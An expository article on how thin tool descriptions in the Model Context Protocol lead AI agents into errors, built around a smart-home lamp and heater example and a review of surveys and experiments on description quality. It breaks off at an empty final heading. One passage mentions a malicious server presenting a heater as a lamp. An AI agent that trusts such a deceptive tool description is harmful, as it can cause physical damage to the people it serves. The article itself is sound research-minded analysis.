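# Thin tool and device descriptions as a cause of AI agent error

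## What an AI agent is told about its tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as sending a message, deleting a file or switching on a heater. The agent normally cannot see the program behind the tool. It relies on a *tool description*, which is everything it reads about the tool before calling it: a name, some explanatory text, a *schema* (the machine-readable list of the tool's parameters and their data types) and perhaps a few hints about behavior. From this the agent has to work out how to write the call and what the call will do. A description can be adequate for writing the call but nearly useless for predicting its effects. It is an empirical question how many agent errors come from that mismatch and how many from poor reasoning or a vague request, and it is hard to answer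 because models draw on a good deal of general knowledge to fill in what a description leaves out.

Many tool descriptions reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 that lets servers offer tools to AI agents (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Developers now download its software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to a count published with the release of the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

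### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether to take a coat in New York, and the agent runs inside an application connected to a weather server. The application uses a separate component, called a client, to communicate with each server.

The client requests a list of tools from the server, which replies with one entry per tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, gives a sample entry named `get_weather` with the description "Get current weather information for a location". Its schema has one required string parameter, `location`, with a note that it can be a city name or zip code.

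Next the application gathers the lists from all its servers into one registry and puts the entries into the model's context, the text the model works from when it generates its next words. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this step in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* In their example, a user's question about Apple's quarterly income goes to the model together with the name, description and input schema of every available tool, and the model plans from those. According to the MCP documentation, the protocol does not dictate how an application manages the context, so the application's developer decides whether the model also receives anything else in an entry, such as the hints.

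The model then writes a call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each parameter, here `get_weather` and "New York". Writing the call has no effect by itself. The application intercepts the text, and the client passes it to the right server. The call can be stopped before the client passes it on, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to do this.

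The server checks the arguments, runs the program behind the tool and returns a result (72°F and partly cloudy in the sample). The application adds the result to the model's context, and the model then either writes another call or answers the user.

MCP distinguishes two kinds of failure in tool calls. If the agent asks for a tool that does not exist, or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error. If the request is valid but the tool cannot carry it out, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, for example that a departure date must be in the future, so that the model can read it and try again. Neither covers a valid call that runs without error but does something nobody wanted, which the server reports as a success.

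### What the types settle and what they leave open

The Model Context Protocol's schema reference requires a tool's author to supply only a name and an input schema. A description is optional, and the reference compares it to a "hint" for the model.

Another sample tool in the specification, `execute_sql`, is described only as "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner" (Spanner is a database service). It takes two required strings, a region and a query, and a call that omits either one will fail. The types define these requirements, so a program can check that both values are present and are text. This is enough information for an agent to write a valid call every time.

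One branch of testing measures roughly this skill. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the standard benchmark of how well models call functions, and it includes thousands of tasks, from one-off requests to long conversations. Patil, Mao and colleagues explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the benchmark can cover so many functions because it checks the structure of each call without running every tool.

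Almost everything else about `execute_sql` is still unspecified. Its input is a string whether the query reads a table or empties it. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool with the same name for another of the company's databases, and its sample queries include creating a dataset, deleting rows from a table and dropping the dataset. An agent that knows SQL can tell the general effect of a query it has written, but it can't learn from SQL whether this particular database is live or a test copy, so it doesn't know how much a mistake would affect. It also can't learn whether there is a backup from which to undo a deletion, or whether another job has to finish first. If the reply gets lost, the agent has to decide whether to send the query again. Repeating a query that only reads is harmless, but repeating one that adds a payment record can leave two records where there should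 be one, unless the database blocks duplicates.

Units are a smaller matter, but they show the difference between a value's type and its meaning. The specification has a second weather tool whose output includes a temperature of type "number". The unit, Celsius, appears only in the free text beside it. Without that text, the schema would still be valid and every value would pass the same checks. The result from `get_weather`, earlier on the same page, is in Fahrenheit.

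Tool authors have some guidance on what belongs in a description. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) treats a tool as context as much as software, and says a good description should cover, among other things, possible side effects and how to handle errors. Bousetouane works for a firm that makes software for testing agents, but the advice is hardly controversial. Tool authors can include this information in the free text, but none of the required fields call for it.

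### A lamp and a heater

All of this is easier to see with a physical device. Consider an invented tool for a smart home, `set_power(device_id, on)`, with the following entry:

```json
{
  "name": "set_power",
  "description": "Turn a device on or off",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "device_id": { "type": "string" },
      "on": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["device_id", "on"]
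  }
}
```

The house has two devices, a bedside lamp (`dev_17`) and an electric heater (`dev_18`). The agent operates both through the same function, with the same description and types, and the two calls differ by one character. A test that looks only at the structure of the calls cannot distinguish them by risk.

An *effect* is a change that a call makes in the world outside the agent, whether in data, money, other people's knowledge or physical conditions. Switching on `dev_17` lights a lamp, while switching on `dev_18` starts a heater, which warms the room and anything in front of its grille. If the lamp draws 8 watts and the heater 2,000, the heater also uses 250 times as much electricity for as long as it runs. The heater's description covers only its switch and leaves out these effects.

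A *precondition* is something that must be true before a call for it to work or to be safe. Both devices need mains power and a network connection to work. If the connection is down, the server can return an error, which the agent can learn from. To be safe, the heater must also have no blanket hanging over it, but the agent gets the same "OK" whether or not the blanket is there. An agent will learn the preconditions for working by trial and error, but this is a poor way to learn the preconditions for safety, because breaking them produces no error message in the result of the call.

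The device can't be relied on to catch the problem either. Many household devices now follow Matter, an industry standard from the Connectivity Standards Alliance that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together. Matter describes a device through *clusters*, each a named bundle of attributes (readable state) and commands for one function, such as On/Off. The Alliance's developer handbook lists version 1.6, from June 2026, as the latest. According to the Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, thermostats today may execute any instruction they receive, regardless of what the user has recently done or prefers. Version 1.6 offers an alternative for thermostats. A plain heater on a switched socket presumably also responds to any instruction, whatever the user has done or prefers.

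A call is *idempotent* if making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. A tool that toggled a heater's power would not be idempotent, because the second call would undo the first. Calling `set_power` with `on` set to true is idempotent with respect to the switch, since a heater that is on stays on, but it may not be with respect to the room's temperature. If the heater has a safety timer that shuts it off after two hours, and each "on" command restarts the timer, a second call adds heating time. An agent that gets no reply to its first call would need to know about the timer to judge whether it can safely send another, and the entry above doesn't mention it.

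A *destructive call* is one that deletes or overwrites data, reaches other people, moves money or acts physically in a way that cannot easily be undone. Switching on the lamp is not destructive, because switching it off restores things almost completely. Switching on the heater can be destructive, because switching it off lets the room cool but does not repair a scorched curtain. The `set_power` tool therefore cannot be classified as destructive or non-destructive in itself, since the answer depends on the value of a string parameter and on the state of the living room.

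A tool can be both "destructive" and "idempotent", though people sometimes assume that a call that is safe to repeat must be safe to make. Deleting a user account is the standard counterexample. *Annotations & input examples*, part of the documentation for the web framework Nuxt, gives its sample deletion tool both labels. It calls the tool idempotent because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect, but the first call still deletes the account.

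A *thin description* gives an agent enough information to make a valid call but not enough to predict what the call will do. The description of `set_power` is equally thin for both devices, though this hardly matters for the lamp.

Whether a tool description is thin has little to do with its length. Hasan and colleagues reproduce the description of a real tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance. In about a dozen lines, it specifies the columns in the result and the permitted values of two parameters, which helps the agent form the call or read the answer. It doesn't mention the tool's effects. That omission matters little here because the tool only looks up prices, but a similar description of a tool that bought shares could leave an agent to guess when the order becomes final.

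Thinness also depends on what the reader already knows. If the heater's ID were `living_room_heater` instead of `dev_18`, a model trained on thousands of pages about heaters could fill in much of what the entry lacks, without any change to the schema. It still could not infer the blanket or the timer from the name. Names often supply missing information in real tools. For example, the name `delete_file` is enough to show roughly what the tool does. A thin description therefore makes an error possible but not certain, because the agent may guess well. An agent may also make an error when it has every fact it needs.

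### Four hints

MCP does have a place for information about effects. An *effect hint* is a short label on a tool, such as read-only or destructive, that nothing enforces. MCP has four, each of them optional and each either true or false. Going by the definitions in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, their meanings when true are:

- *Read-only*: the tool does not change anything in its environment.
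- *Destructive*: the tool may make changes that go beyond adding something new.
- *Idempotent*: calling the tool again with the same arguments has no additional effect on its environment.
- *Open-world*: the tool may deal with an unpredictable range of outside entities, as a web search does, where a tool for the agent's own memory would not.

In MCP, "destructive" has a narrower meaning than in the heater example. Its opposite is "only additive updates", and on a plain reading an email to the wrong person is additive, because it adds a message to an inbox and deletes nothing. Yet the email still reaches another person, and the sender cannot simply take it back.

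The hints also apply to a whole tool, while the danger in the heater example comes from a particular call. `set_power` gets one set of four labels for every device in the house. It is not read-only, and most authors would mark it idempotent without considering the timer. Neither value of the destructive label fits, because true may trigger a warning every time somebody turns on a lamp, and false also labels turning on the heater as non-destructive.

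## When a thin description is the cause of an error

The gaps in the `set_power` entry do not by themselves make it the cause of a fire. Getting from a gap in a description to an error takes four premises:

1. The right action depends on some fact.
2. The tool description omits that fact.
3. The agent cannot infer it from general knowledge.
4. The agent cannot find it out safely before acting.

If all four conditions hold, the agent cannot reliably act correctly. It may still do so by luck, or because the fact is nearly always the same.

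Computer scientists made a version of this argument before language models used tools. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) proved that if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must also know that it holds. In one example, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. The machine loses its connection to the bank and turns away Alice, who has plenty. The rule mentions only her account, not what the machine knows, but the machine has to refuse because if it paid Alice without checking, it would also pay a customer with an empty account.

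In Moses's proof, an agent does not know that a condition holds if there is a possible situation in which it has exactly the same information and the condition is false. If the agent acts without knowing, and its information determines what it does, it will also act in that situation and break the rule. Knowledge in this sense does not require a mind, and Moses counts a light switch in the "off" position as knowing that the lamp is dark.

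### Two situations that look the same

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, adapts the idea to tools. An interface has *operational ambiguity* when two histories, h and h′, satisfy both of these lines:

```
Γ_I(h) = Γ_I(h′)
A_τ^safe(h) ∩ A_τ^safe(h′) = ∅
```

Here I is the interface, meaning everything through which the agent deals with the tool, and Γ_I(h) is what the agent can observe through it after history h. τ is the task, and A_τ^safe(h) is the set of next actions that fit the task's rules and safety requirements after h. The first line means the agent observes the same thing in both cases, and the second means the two sets of safe actions share no members.

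Wang's main case is a call whose reply gets lost, but the definition also applies before a first call. Suppose a user tells the agent to have `dev_18` on by six o'clock and then boards a plane. In h, `dev_18` is a lamp. In h′, it is a heater with a blanket over it. The agent reads the same entry in both cases, so the first line of the definition holds. If the task counts a dark room as a failure, the only acceptable action is to switch the device on in h and leave it off in h′. The agent cannot choose correctly in both cases, however well the model reasons.

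Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, which Moses's proof does not cover, but randomness does not solve the agent's problem. If the agent switches the device on with probability p, it is right with probability p when the device is the lamp and 1 − p when it is the heater. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

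Strict operational ambiguity is presumably much rarer than thin descriptions, though. If the user can answer a message, asking what `dev_18` is becomes acceptable in both histories, so the sets of acceptable actions overlap and the ambiguity disappears. The same happens if the task accepts a refusal. Even when the ambiguity remains, it only rules out a guarantee that the agent will act correctly, and the agent may still rarely err. If 999 out of 1,000 such devices are harmless, an agent that always switches them on will be right 99.9 percent of the time. Wang accepts that a stronger model may guess the likelier state from prior knowledge, and doesn't claim that every agent failure comes from a lack of information.

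The interface can remove the ambiguity in two ways. It can reveal something that differs between h and h′, such as a field that identifies `dev_18` as a heater. Or it can make one action safe in both. For example, if the heater cut its own power when covered, the agent could safely switch the device on without knowing what it was. A better description can do only the first, and not always, because some consequences depend on circumstances that no fixed text can include, such as today's blanket. The description can still state the precondition that nothing may cover the grille. An agent that has read this still doesn't know about the blanket, but it has a reason to ask whether anything is covering the grille.

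### What a name gives away

Names such as `delete_file` can make up for some missing text, and several groups have measured how much models rely on names by removing them. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced every tool name with a code such as `func_12` and made the argument names equally uninformative. Performance fell by only 3 percent in a collection where each of 1,200 tools had an informative description, but it fell to nearly zero in two collections of more generic tools. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) masked parts of the tool definitions for an agent that repairs broken software builds. The agent succeeded at the first attempt 74.0 percent of the time with nothing masked, 73.5 percent with the names masked, and 63.4 percent with keywords in the descriptions masked. Names and descriptions evidently give some of the same information, and an agent can often do without the name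 if the description is good.

A tool's name can also cause errors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed tools' names, for instance from `translateAmharic` to `lang_convert_amh`, but kept the descriptions accurate. Four recent models, run without extended reasoning, chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in 3.9 to 8.6 percent of tasks with the original names and 19.6 to 31.4 percent with the new ones. Rewriting the descriptions but keeping the names raised the rate less, to between 9.1 and 14.6 percent. The likely reason is that models associate a request with a particular tool name. When Qi and colleagues removed the tool list altogether, six other models still tended to produce the same tool name repeatedly for a given request, and those with a stronger tendency to do so made more errors when the real tool had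 a different name.

In these cases the model was given an accurate description, so missing text can't have caused the errors. The three results are hard to reconcile, partly because they measure different things. But a meaningless code may lead a model to use the description when a plausible name would not.

None of the three studies directly tests whether a model can predict what a tool call will do. Qi and colleagues scored the choice of tool, and *Automating Android Build Repair* scored whether the repair worked. A tool's name may be enough for a model to choose it without showing, for example, whether a deleted file goes to a recycle bin.

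### Looking, trying and asking

An agent that lacks a fact can often get it, most safely by reading the state of the system. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a read-only check on whether an action has had its intended effect. The check changes nothing, so the agent can repeat it freely. It returns yes, no or unknown, the last because some systems take a while to show an update. Reading also gives the agent only what the system records, and a smart plug may not record what is plugged into it.

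An agent can also learn what a tool does by trying it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) tests whether agents can learn poorly documented tools this way. Trying the tool is reasonable for a search engine, but *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) notes that a response in one state does not guarantee the same response in another. A heater that ran safely yesterday may be unsafe today if someone has since put a blanket on it. Agents also aren't especially good at exploring. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave them up to 100 steps in three environments with no task to do, and counted how many important states, objects and places they discovered. It found a marked deficit in exploration, which could lower success on a later task.

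An agent can also ask the user for missing details, but agents differ widely in how often they do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents with incomplete instructions for running software systems. DeepSeek-v4 asked the user in 1.7 percent of runs and Claude Haiku in up to 44.5 percent. The rate also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs under one harness and 10.5 percent under another. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had agents work for simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent) asked a clarifying question in more than 5 percent of cases. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24 percent concerned something the user had omitted and 53 percent concerned something the user had already stated.

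Sometimes an agent mentions relevant information too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents incomplete tool output before an irreversible cancellation. When Qwen3.5-27B went ahead under one form of incomplete output, its final message mentioned another matching record in 63 percent of runs, but the cancellation had already gone through.

Asking the user a question helps only if the user knows the answer. In one typical failure in *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant, the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, and the website had data for 2024. The owner of a heater may likewise not know what a second "on" command does to the timer.

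An agent often could find out a fact that is missing from a tool or device description but doesn't. The error then has two causes, the gap in the description and the agent's failure to check, and fixing either would prevent it.

### Defects that do no harm

More information won't prevent an error if the agent ignores it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found that agents consistently came across relevant but unexpected information and then failed to use it. There is similar evidence about MCP's effect hints. The four premises make the missing fact necessary for reliable action, but not sufficient.

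The best evidence on how often defective text leads to failure comes from a study of agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts and configuration files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, such as documentation that describes a feature the code lacks. About two thirds of the skills had at least one inconsistency.

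They then built 49 tasks, each around a single inconsistency, and worded the requests so that the most direct solution would run into it. Each of three models attempted every task three times with no skill, three times with the original skill and three times with a minimally repaired one. A program scored each result by the share of checks it passed.

| Model | Score, no skill | Score, original | Score, repaired | Defect led to failure | Agent recovered |
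|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 44 of 147 | 40 of 147 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 35 of 147 | 33 of 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 18 of 147 | 82 of 147 |

The agents read the skill in 97.1 percent of the 441 runs with the original version. The defect led to a failure that the repair removed in only 97 runs (22 percent). In 155 (35 percent), the agent ran into the defect and still passed the relevant checks. In 103, the agent failed those checks with both the original and the repaired version, and in the rest it never read the skill, avoided the faulty part or used it without consequence. The same 49 defects lowered one model's score by 0.136 points and another's by 0.023. The number of defects in a set of texts is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures, and the number of thin descriptions is unlikely to be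 a better one.

Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the defects, so agents in ordinary use probably meet them less often. But there is reason to expect worse results for omissions. Agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases where documentation and code contradicted each other, which an agent can notice. Promises of absent features are harder to spot, and they accounted for 41 of the 97 failures. An omission, such as a missing sentence about blankets, is even harder to spot.

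### Other causes of the same accident

When a heater scorches a curtain, the cause may be something a fuller tool description would not have prevented. The user may have said "switch it on" and meant the lamp. The agent may have read that the grille must be clear but planned to check it only after switching the heater on. Or the agent may have sent a correct "off" command to a heater with a stuck relay.

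When a description is deliberately false, the remedy is to establish which servers to trust. If a malicious server presents the heater as a lamp, the description does cause the error, but asking for more text won't help because the same server would write it.

Some tests separate these causes. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) has separate conditions for ambiguous goals and malfunctioning tools. An agent earns the largest part of its score in the first condition by changing nothing until the ambiguity is resolved, and in the second by honestly acknowledging the failure. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes malformed calls from valid calls that are inappropriate for the task. Sigdel and Baral gave a model the same information about its tools as prose, as a formal schema, and as a schema with detailed error messages. The schemas reduced malformed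 calls but not inappropriate ones. This is weak evidence because they tested only one very small model, which completed no task in any condition. Inappropriate calls can also result from either poor planning or missing information, and it is impossible to tell which from the calls alone.

### Changing only the description

To test whether a thin description causes errors, an experimenter can change only the description, keep the model, task and system fixed, and see whether the error rate changes. If 20 out of 100 runs go wrong with the thin description and 14 out of 100 with the full one, the omission accounts for a net 6 of the 20 errors, or 30 percent. This is a net figure because the longer text can also cause errors. Of the 103 runs in which Fan and colleagues saw both versions of a skill fail, the repaired version did worse in 28.

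If adding the fact to the description doesn't change the error rate, either the agent already had the fact or it ignored the new text, and the only way to tell is to check what the agent did. The result also applies only to the models tested, because a more capable model may infer details that a weaker one needs in the description.

An experiment meant to test a description can easily change something else as well. Fan and colleagues often repaired a skill by altering its code to match the documentation, so their gains don't come from wording alone. Removing a whole tool is a worse test. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) explains that the agent then loses both the operation and the information the tool displayed, and one can't tell from the drop in success which of them it needed. The order of the descriptions can also affect results. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) shuffled it, and performance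 changed considerably on tasks where the tools offered no advantage. A careful experiment therefore also needs a control text of similar length, in the same place, that adds nothing about the tool's effects.

Experiments of this kind are the strongest evidence, but they are fairly scarce because research on agents has usually treated tool documentation as a fixed input, as *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) observes. Wang, whose experiments set up failures on purpose, also warns that the results do not show how often such failures happen in real use.

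Correlations are weaker evidence that thin descriptions cause errors. Bousetouane compared poor, structured and hardened contexts in 300 conversations, with the model fixed within each setting. The average tool-use score rose from 3.46 with the poor context to 6.25 with the structured one. However, the tool schemas, the description of the agent's role and the background documents all improved together, so the gain can't be credited to the schemas. Ratings of schema quality correlated with tool-use scores (r = 0.47, or about 22 percent of the variation), but AI jurors supplied both.

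Incident reports are the weakest evidence that a thin description caused an error, though they are the best evidence that the error happens outside a laboratory and of its consequences. An incident happens once, with one description, so nobody can tell from it whether the same agent would have made the same error with a better description.

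## What tool descriptions leave out, and whether filling the gaps helps

Researchers have surveyed thousands of real tool descriptions and found most of them incomplete. The extent of the gaps they find depends heavily on the standard they use, and the standards so far include little about a tool's effects on the world. Other experiments have tested how adding or removing text in descriptions changes agents' success.

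### Six components of a description

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers that earlier research had used. Organizations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintain 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. The researchers requested each server's tool list, as an agent's application would.

To decide what a description should contain, the researchers started from Anthropic's guidance for tool authors and had an AI research agent find 15 more sources, including tutorials, blog posts, Reddit discussions and research articles. Two of the researchers went through these and identified six components of a description. Nine of the 15 sources mentioned a tool's purpose and eight its parameters, but only two mentioned its limitations.

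Three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) then scored each component of each description from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the three scores and counted an average below 3 as a defect. An Airbnb search tool, for example, got 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, which averages about 2.7, so they counted its purpose as unclear.

| Component | What it should cover | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
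| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Constraints, caveats and cases where it may fail | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means and does | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
| Examples | Sample uses that add to the explanation without replacing it | 77.9% |

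By this measure, 831 of the 856 tools (97.1 percent) had at least one defect. Official servers did no better than community ones. PayPal's own `create_invoice` was among the low scorers, with the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." An agent can tell from this roughly what the tool is for, but not whether a successful call sends the customer anything.

The 97.1 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a tool counts if it has just one low score. The length component penalizes most one-sentence descriptions, although one sentence may be enough for a tool that returns the time. The 56 percent with an unclear purpose is more worrying, though some of those descriptions are merely vague.

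The rubric is also too lenient in one respect. It has no component for what a call changes, whether the change can be undone or whether the call is safe to repeat, and it doesn't cover MCP's effect hints. The nearest component is limitations, whose top score requires a description to cover what the tool does not return, the bounds of its scope and important constraints. A description of `delete_file` could get top marks on all six components without covering whether a deleted file can be recovered.

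### Comparing the text with the code

A judge that reads only the description has no way of knowing what the author left out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, gave their judge the program code as well. They collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public sources in March 2025, extracted tools' descriptions together with the code behind them, and had GPT-4o-mini list the problems it found in each pair. An automatic procedure sorted the problems, opening a new category whenever one resembled nothing seen before. The researchers ended up with 18 types of defect in four groups:

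- *Accuracy*: wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behavior (931), behavior that doesn't exist (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behavior (72).
- *Functionality*: repeated tool names (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572), no indication of when to use the tool (2,972), confusing indication of when to use it (1,583).
- *Completeness*: no description of return values (3,093), no description of a parameter (1,285), missing side effects (773), no parameter type (14).
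- *Conciseness*: irrelevant detail (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repetition (154).

The entries most relevant to thin descriptions are missing side effects and undeclared behavior, which affect about 7 and 9 percent of servers, respectively, if each count stands for one server. These percentages are rough because the paper treats its counts as servers in some places and as tools or cases in others.

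*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) defines this kind of omission more exactly. A tool has an undeclared state change if

```
∃ e ∈ Ψ_act \ Ψ_claim : MutatesState(e)
```

Ψ_act is the set of side effects the code has, and Ψ_claim is the set the description lists. The condition holds when at least one effect in Ψ_act is missing from Ψ_claim and makes a lasting change to the system's state. A separate category covers tools that use a lot of resources when their descriptions don't mention it. An agent might call these tools for routine jobs with no warning of the load.

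The count of 773 for missing side effects is probably too low. GPT-4o-mini had no checklist of effects, so the count includes only the omissions it detected and listed.

The two surveys also report very different figures where they overlap. Hasan and colleagues found poor parameter explanations in 84 percent of tools, while Wang and colleagues recorded 1,285 cases of a parameter with no description, equivalent to 12 percent of their servers. For guidance on when to use a tool, the figures are 89 percent and 27 percent. Some of the gap is expected because the samples differ and poor explanations are more common than missing ones. But the figures are too far apart for either survey to give a usable estimate of how many tools have thin descriptions.

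### How far to trust the judges

Both surveys use language models as judges. Hasan and colleagues defend this by arguing that models are the main readers of the descriptions in practice. Their three judges also agreed fairly well. Agreement ranged from 0.62 for examples to 0.90 for parameter explanations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

This agreement shows that three models apply a rubric in much the same way, but not that an agent would misread the descriptions they score low. Neither team reports checking its judgments of real descriptions against human ones. Wang and colleagues used only one judge, a small model from 2024, so they couldn't measure agreement between judges.

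Comparing the scores with agents' performance is a more useful check. When Hasan and colleagues rewrote a set of descriptions, the median score for purpose rose from 2 to 5, and the medians for the other components rose from about 1 to about 5. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the new descriptions and was one of the models that scored them, which may have inflated the scores, but the measured improvement was close to the maximum possible. Agents' success rate rose by only a few percentage points. The scores evidently measure some of what affects agents' performance, but not much of it, which is consistent with what Fan and colleagues found about defects in agent skills.

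### Completing the descriptions

GPT-4.1-mini filled in the missing components of the descriptions for the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, including finance, navigation and web search. To keep it from inventing examples and limitations, the researchers first ran the tools on at least one task that should work and one that should fail, and gave the model the logs. Four models then attempted the benchmark with the new descriptions. A task counted as a success only if it passed all its automatic checks.

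| Model | Success, original text | Success, completed text | Steps, original text | Steps, completed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median run became 67 percent longer. Across 24 combinations of four models and six domains, success rose in 13, fell in four (16.67 percent) and stayed the same in six. The researchers could not run the remaining one.

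These figures are less reliable than they look. Rerunning the benchmark with the original descriptions was expensive, so the "original" numbers for the first three models in the table come from results published by the benchmark's creators. Hasan and colleagues ran both conditions themselves only for Qwen3-Next. It solved 36 of the 231 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the new ones, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). Its average run became shorter, although the paper also reports that 74 percent of its tasks took more steps. The gain in success therefore has reasonable support, but the 67 percent is less certain because it depends on comparing runs from two research groups.

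The evidence that fuller descriptions hurt performance is even weaker. The published percentages imply 19 tasks in 3D design, 39 in browser automation and 55 in web search, so three of the four declines amount to a single task each. The fourth is GLM-4.5 on web search, which fell from 15 successes to 10, but the researchers had replaced the original benchmark's search tool, and they acknowledge that this could affect the results. In finance, by contrast, every model gained at least six tasks out of 40.

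There are still good reasons to expect that longer descriptions will sometimes hurt, one being that they may not fit in a model's context. Hasan and colleagues had to leave parameter explanations and examples out of the descriptions they gave Qwen3-Next to stay within its context limit, and they left out the examples for browser tools for every model.

Fuller descriptions can also lead an agent to attempt more than it can finish within the benchmark's step limit. On one Google Maps task, Qwen3-Next went from 9 steps to 19 with the fuller descriptions and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8, but it still failed the task. With these descriptions, models passed at least 80 percent of the checks, but not all of them, on a median of 17 tasks per model, often because of the step limit.

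Some of the added text is also of very little use to a model. The new description of a share-price tool, for example, included a warning about a "contradiction" in the documentation that "requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability".

### Which parts of the text helped

Hasan and colleagues then tested parts of the completed descriptions separately in five of the 24 combinations. They chose three where the full text had helped and two where it had not. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the six components. It omits length because that is a property of the whole text.

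| Text in the description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| All five components | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| All except examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
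| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

No combination is best in every domain. In finance, purpose and guidelines together did better than the full text, and Hasan and colleagues looked into why. The share-price tool returns the previous day's closing price, so its guidelines advise setting the end date one day later than the agent would expect. A model would be unlikely to guess this, and without it a valid call returns the wrong day's price. Parameter explanations added nothing in finance, perhaps because the schema already contained the parameters' names and types.

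The smaller differences are weak evidence. Ten percentage points in finance is four tasks. Across all five combinations, agents solved 57 of 192 tasks with the full text and 61 with the best shorter version, but that comparison favors the shorter version because it was chosen for having the highest score. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference.

### Cutting the text away

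LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, shortened tool descriptions that were already adequate. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on tasks that require a short program combining several tools, such as planning a trip or decoding a message. They deleted the last 25, 50 or 75 percent of every tool description but kept the function signatures, so the model could still see how to write each call. They ran ten trials in each condition.

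With complete descriptions, GPT-4o succeeded 71.3% of the time. The three cuts to the descriptions lowered this to 37.7%, 36.5% and 35.2%, so about half of the model's successes depended on having the prose as well as the signature.

The first cut caused almost all of the loss. Removing a further half of the text added only 0.025 to the loss. Presumably the most important sentences were near the end, and the rest was either redundant or useless without them.

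The result may not carry over to current models. LeVine and colleagues tested seven models in their main experiment, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but cut the documentation only for GPT-4o.

In the same experiment, checking programs against the tool descriptions lowered success when the descriptions were wrong. In LeVine and colleagues' method, a model draws up a checklist from the descriptions and revises its program against the list before running it. This raised GPT-4o's success from 0.713 to 0.831 with complete descriptions, and from 0.352 to 0.560 with the shortest ones. But when the researchers replaced the documented parameter names with generic ones such as `arg0`, using the checklist lowered success from 0.600 to 0.421. The model had copied the wrong names into its checklist, and it rewrote correct calls to match them.

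An agent that relies more on its documentation is more likely to be misled by mistakes in it, so having models fill in thin descriptions in bulk carries a risk. If a heater's description omits the safety timer, a cautious agent may look for more information before it repeats a command, but it has no reason to look if a model has added a plausible but false sentence about how the timer works.

### Restoring a single missing fact

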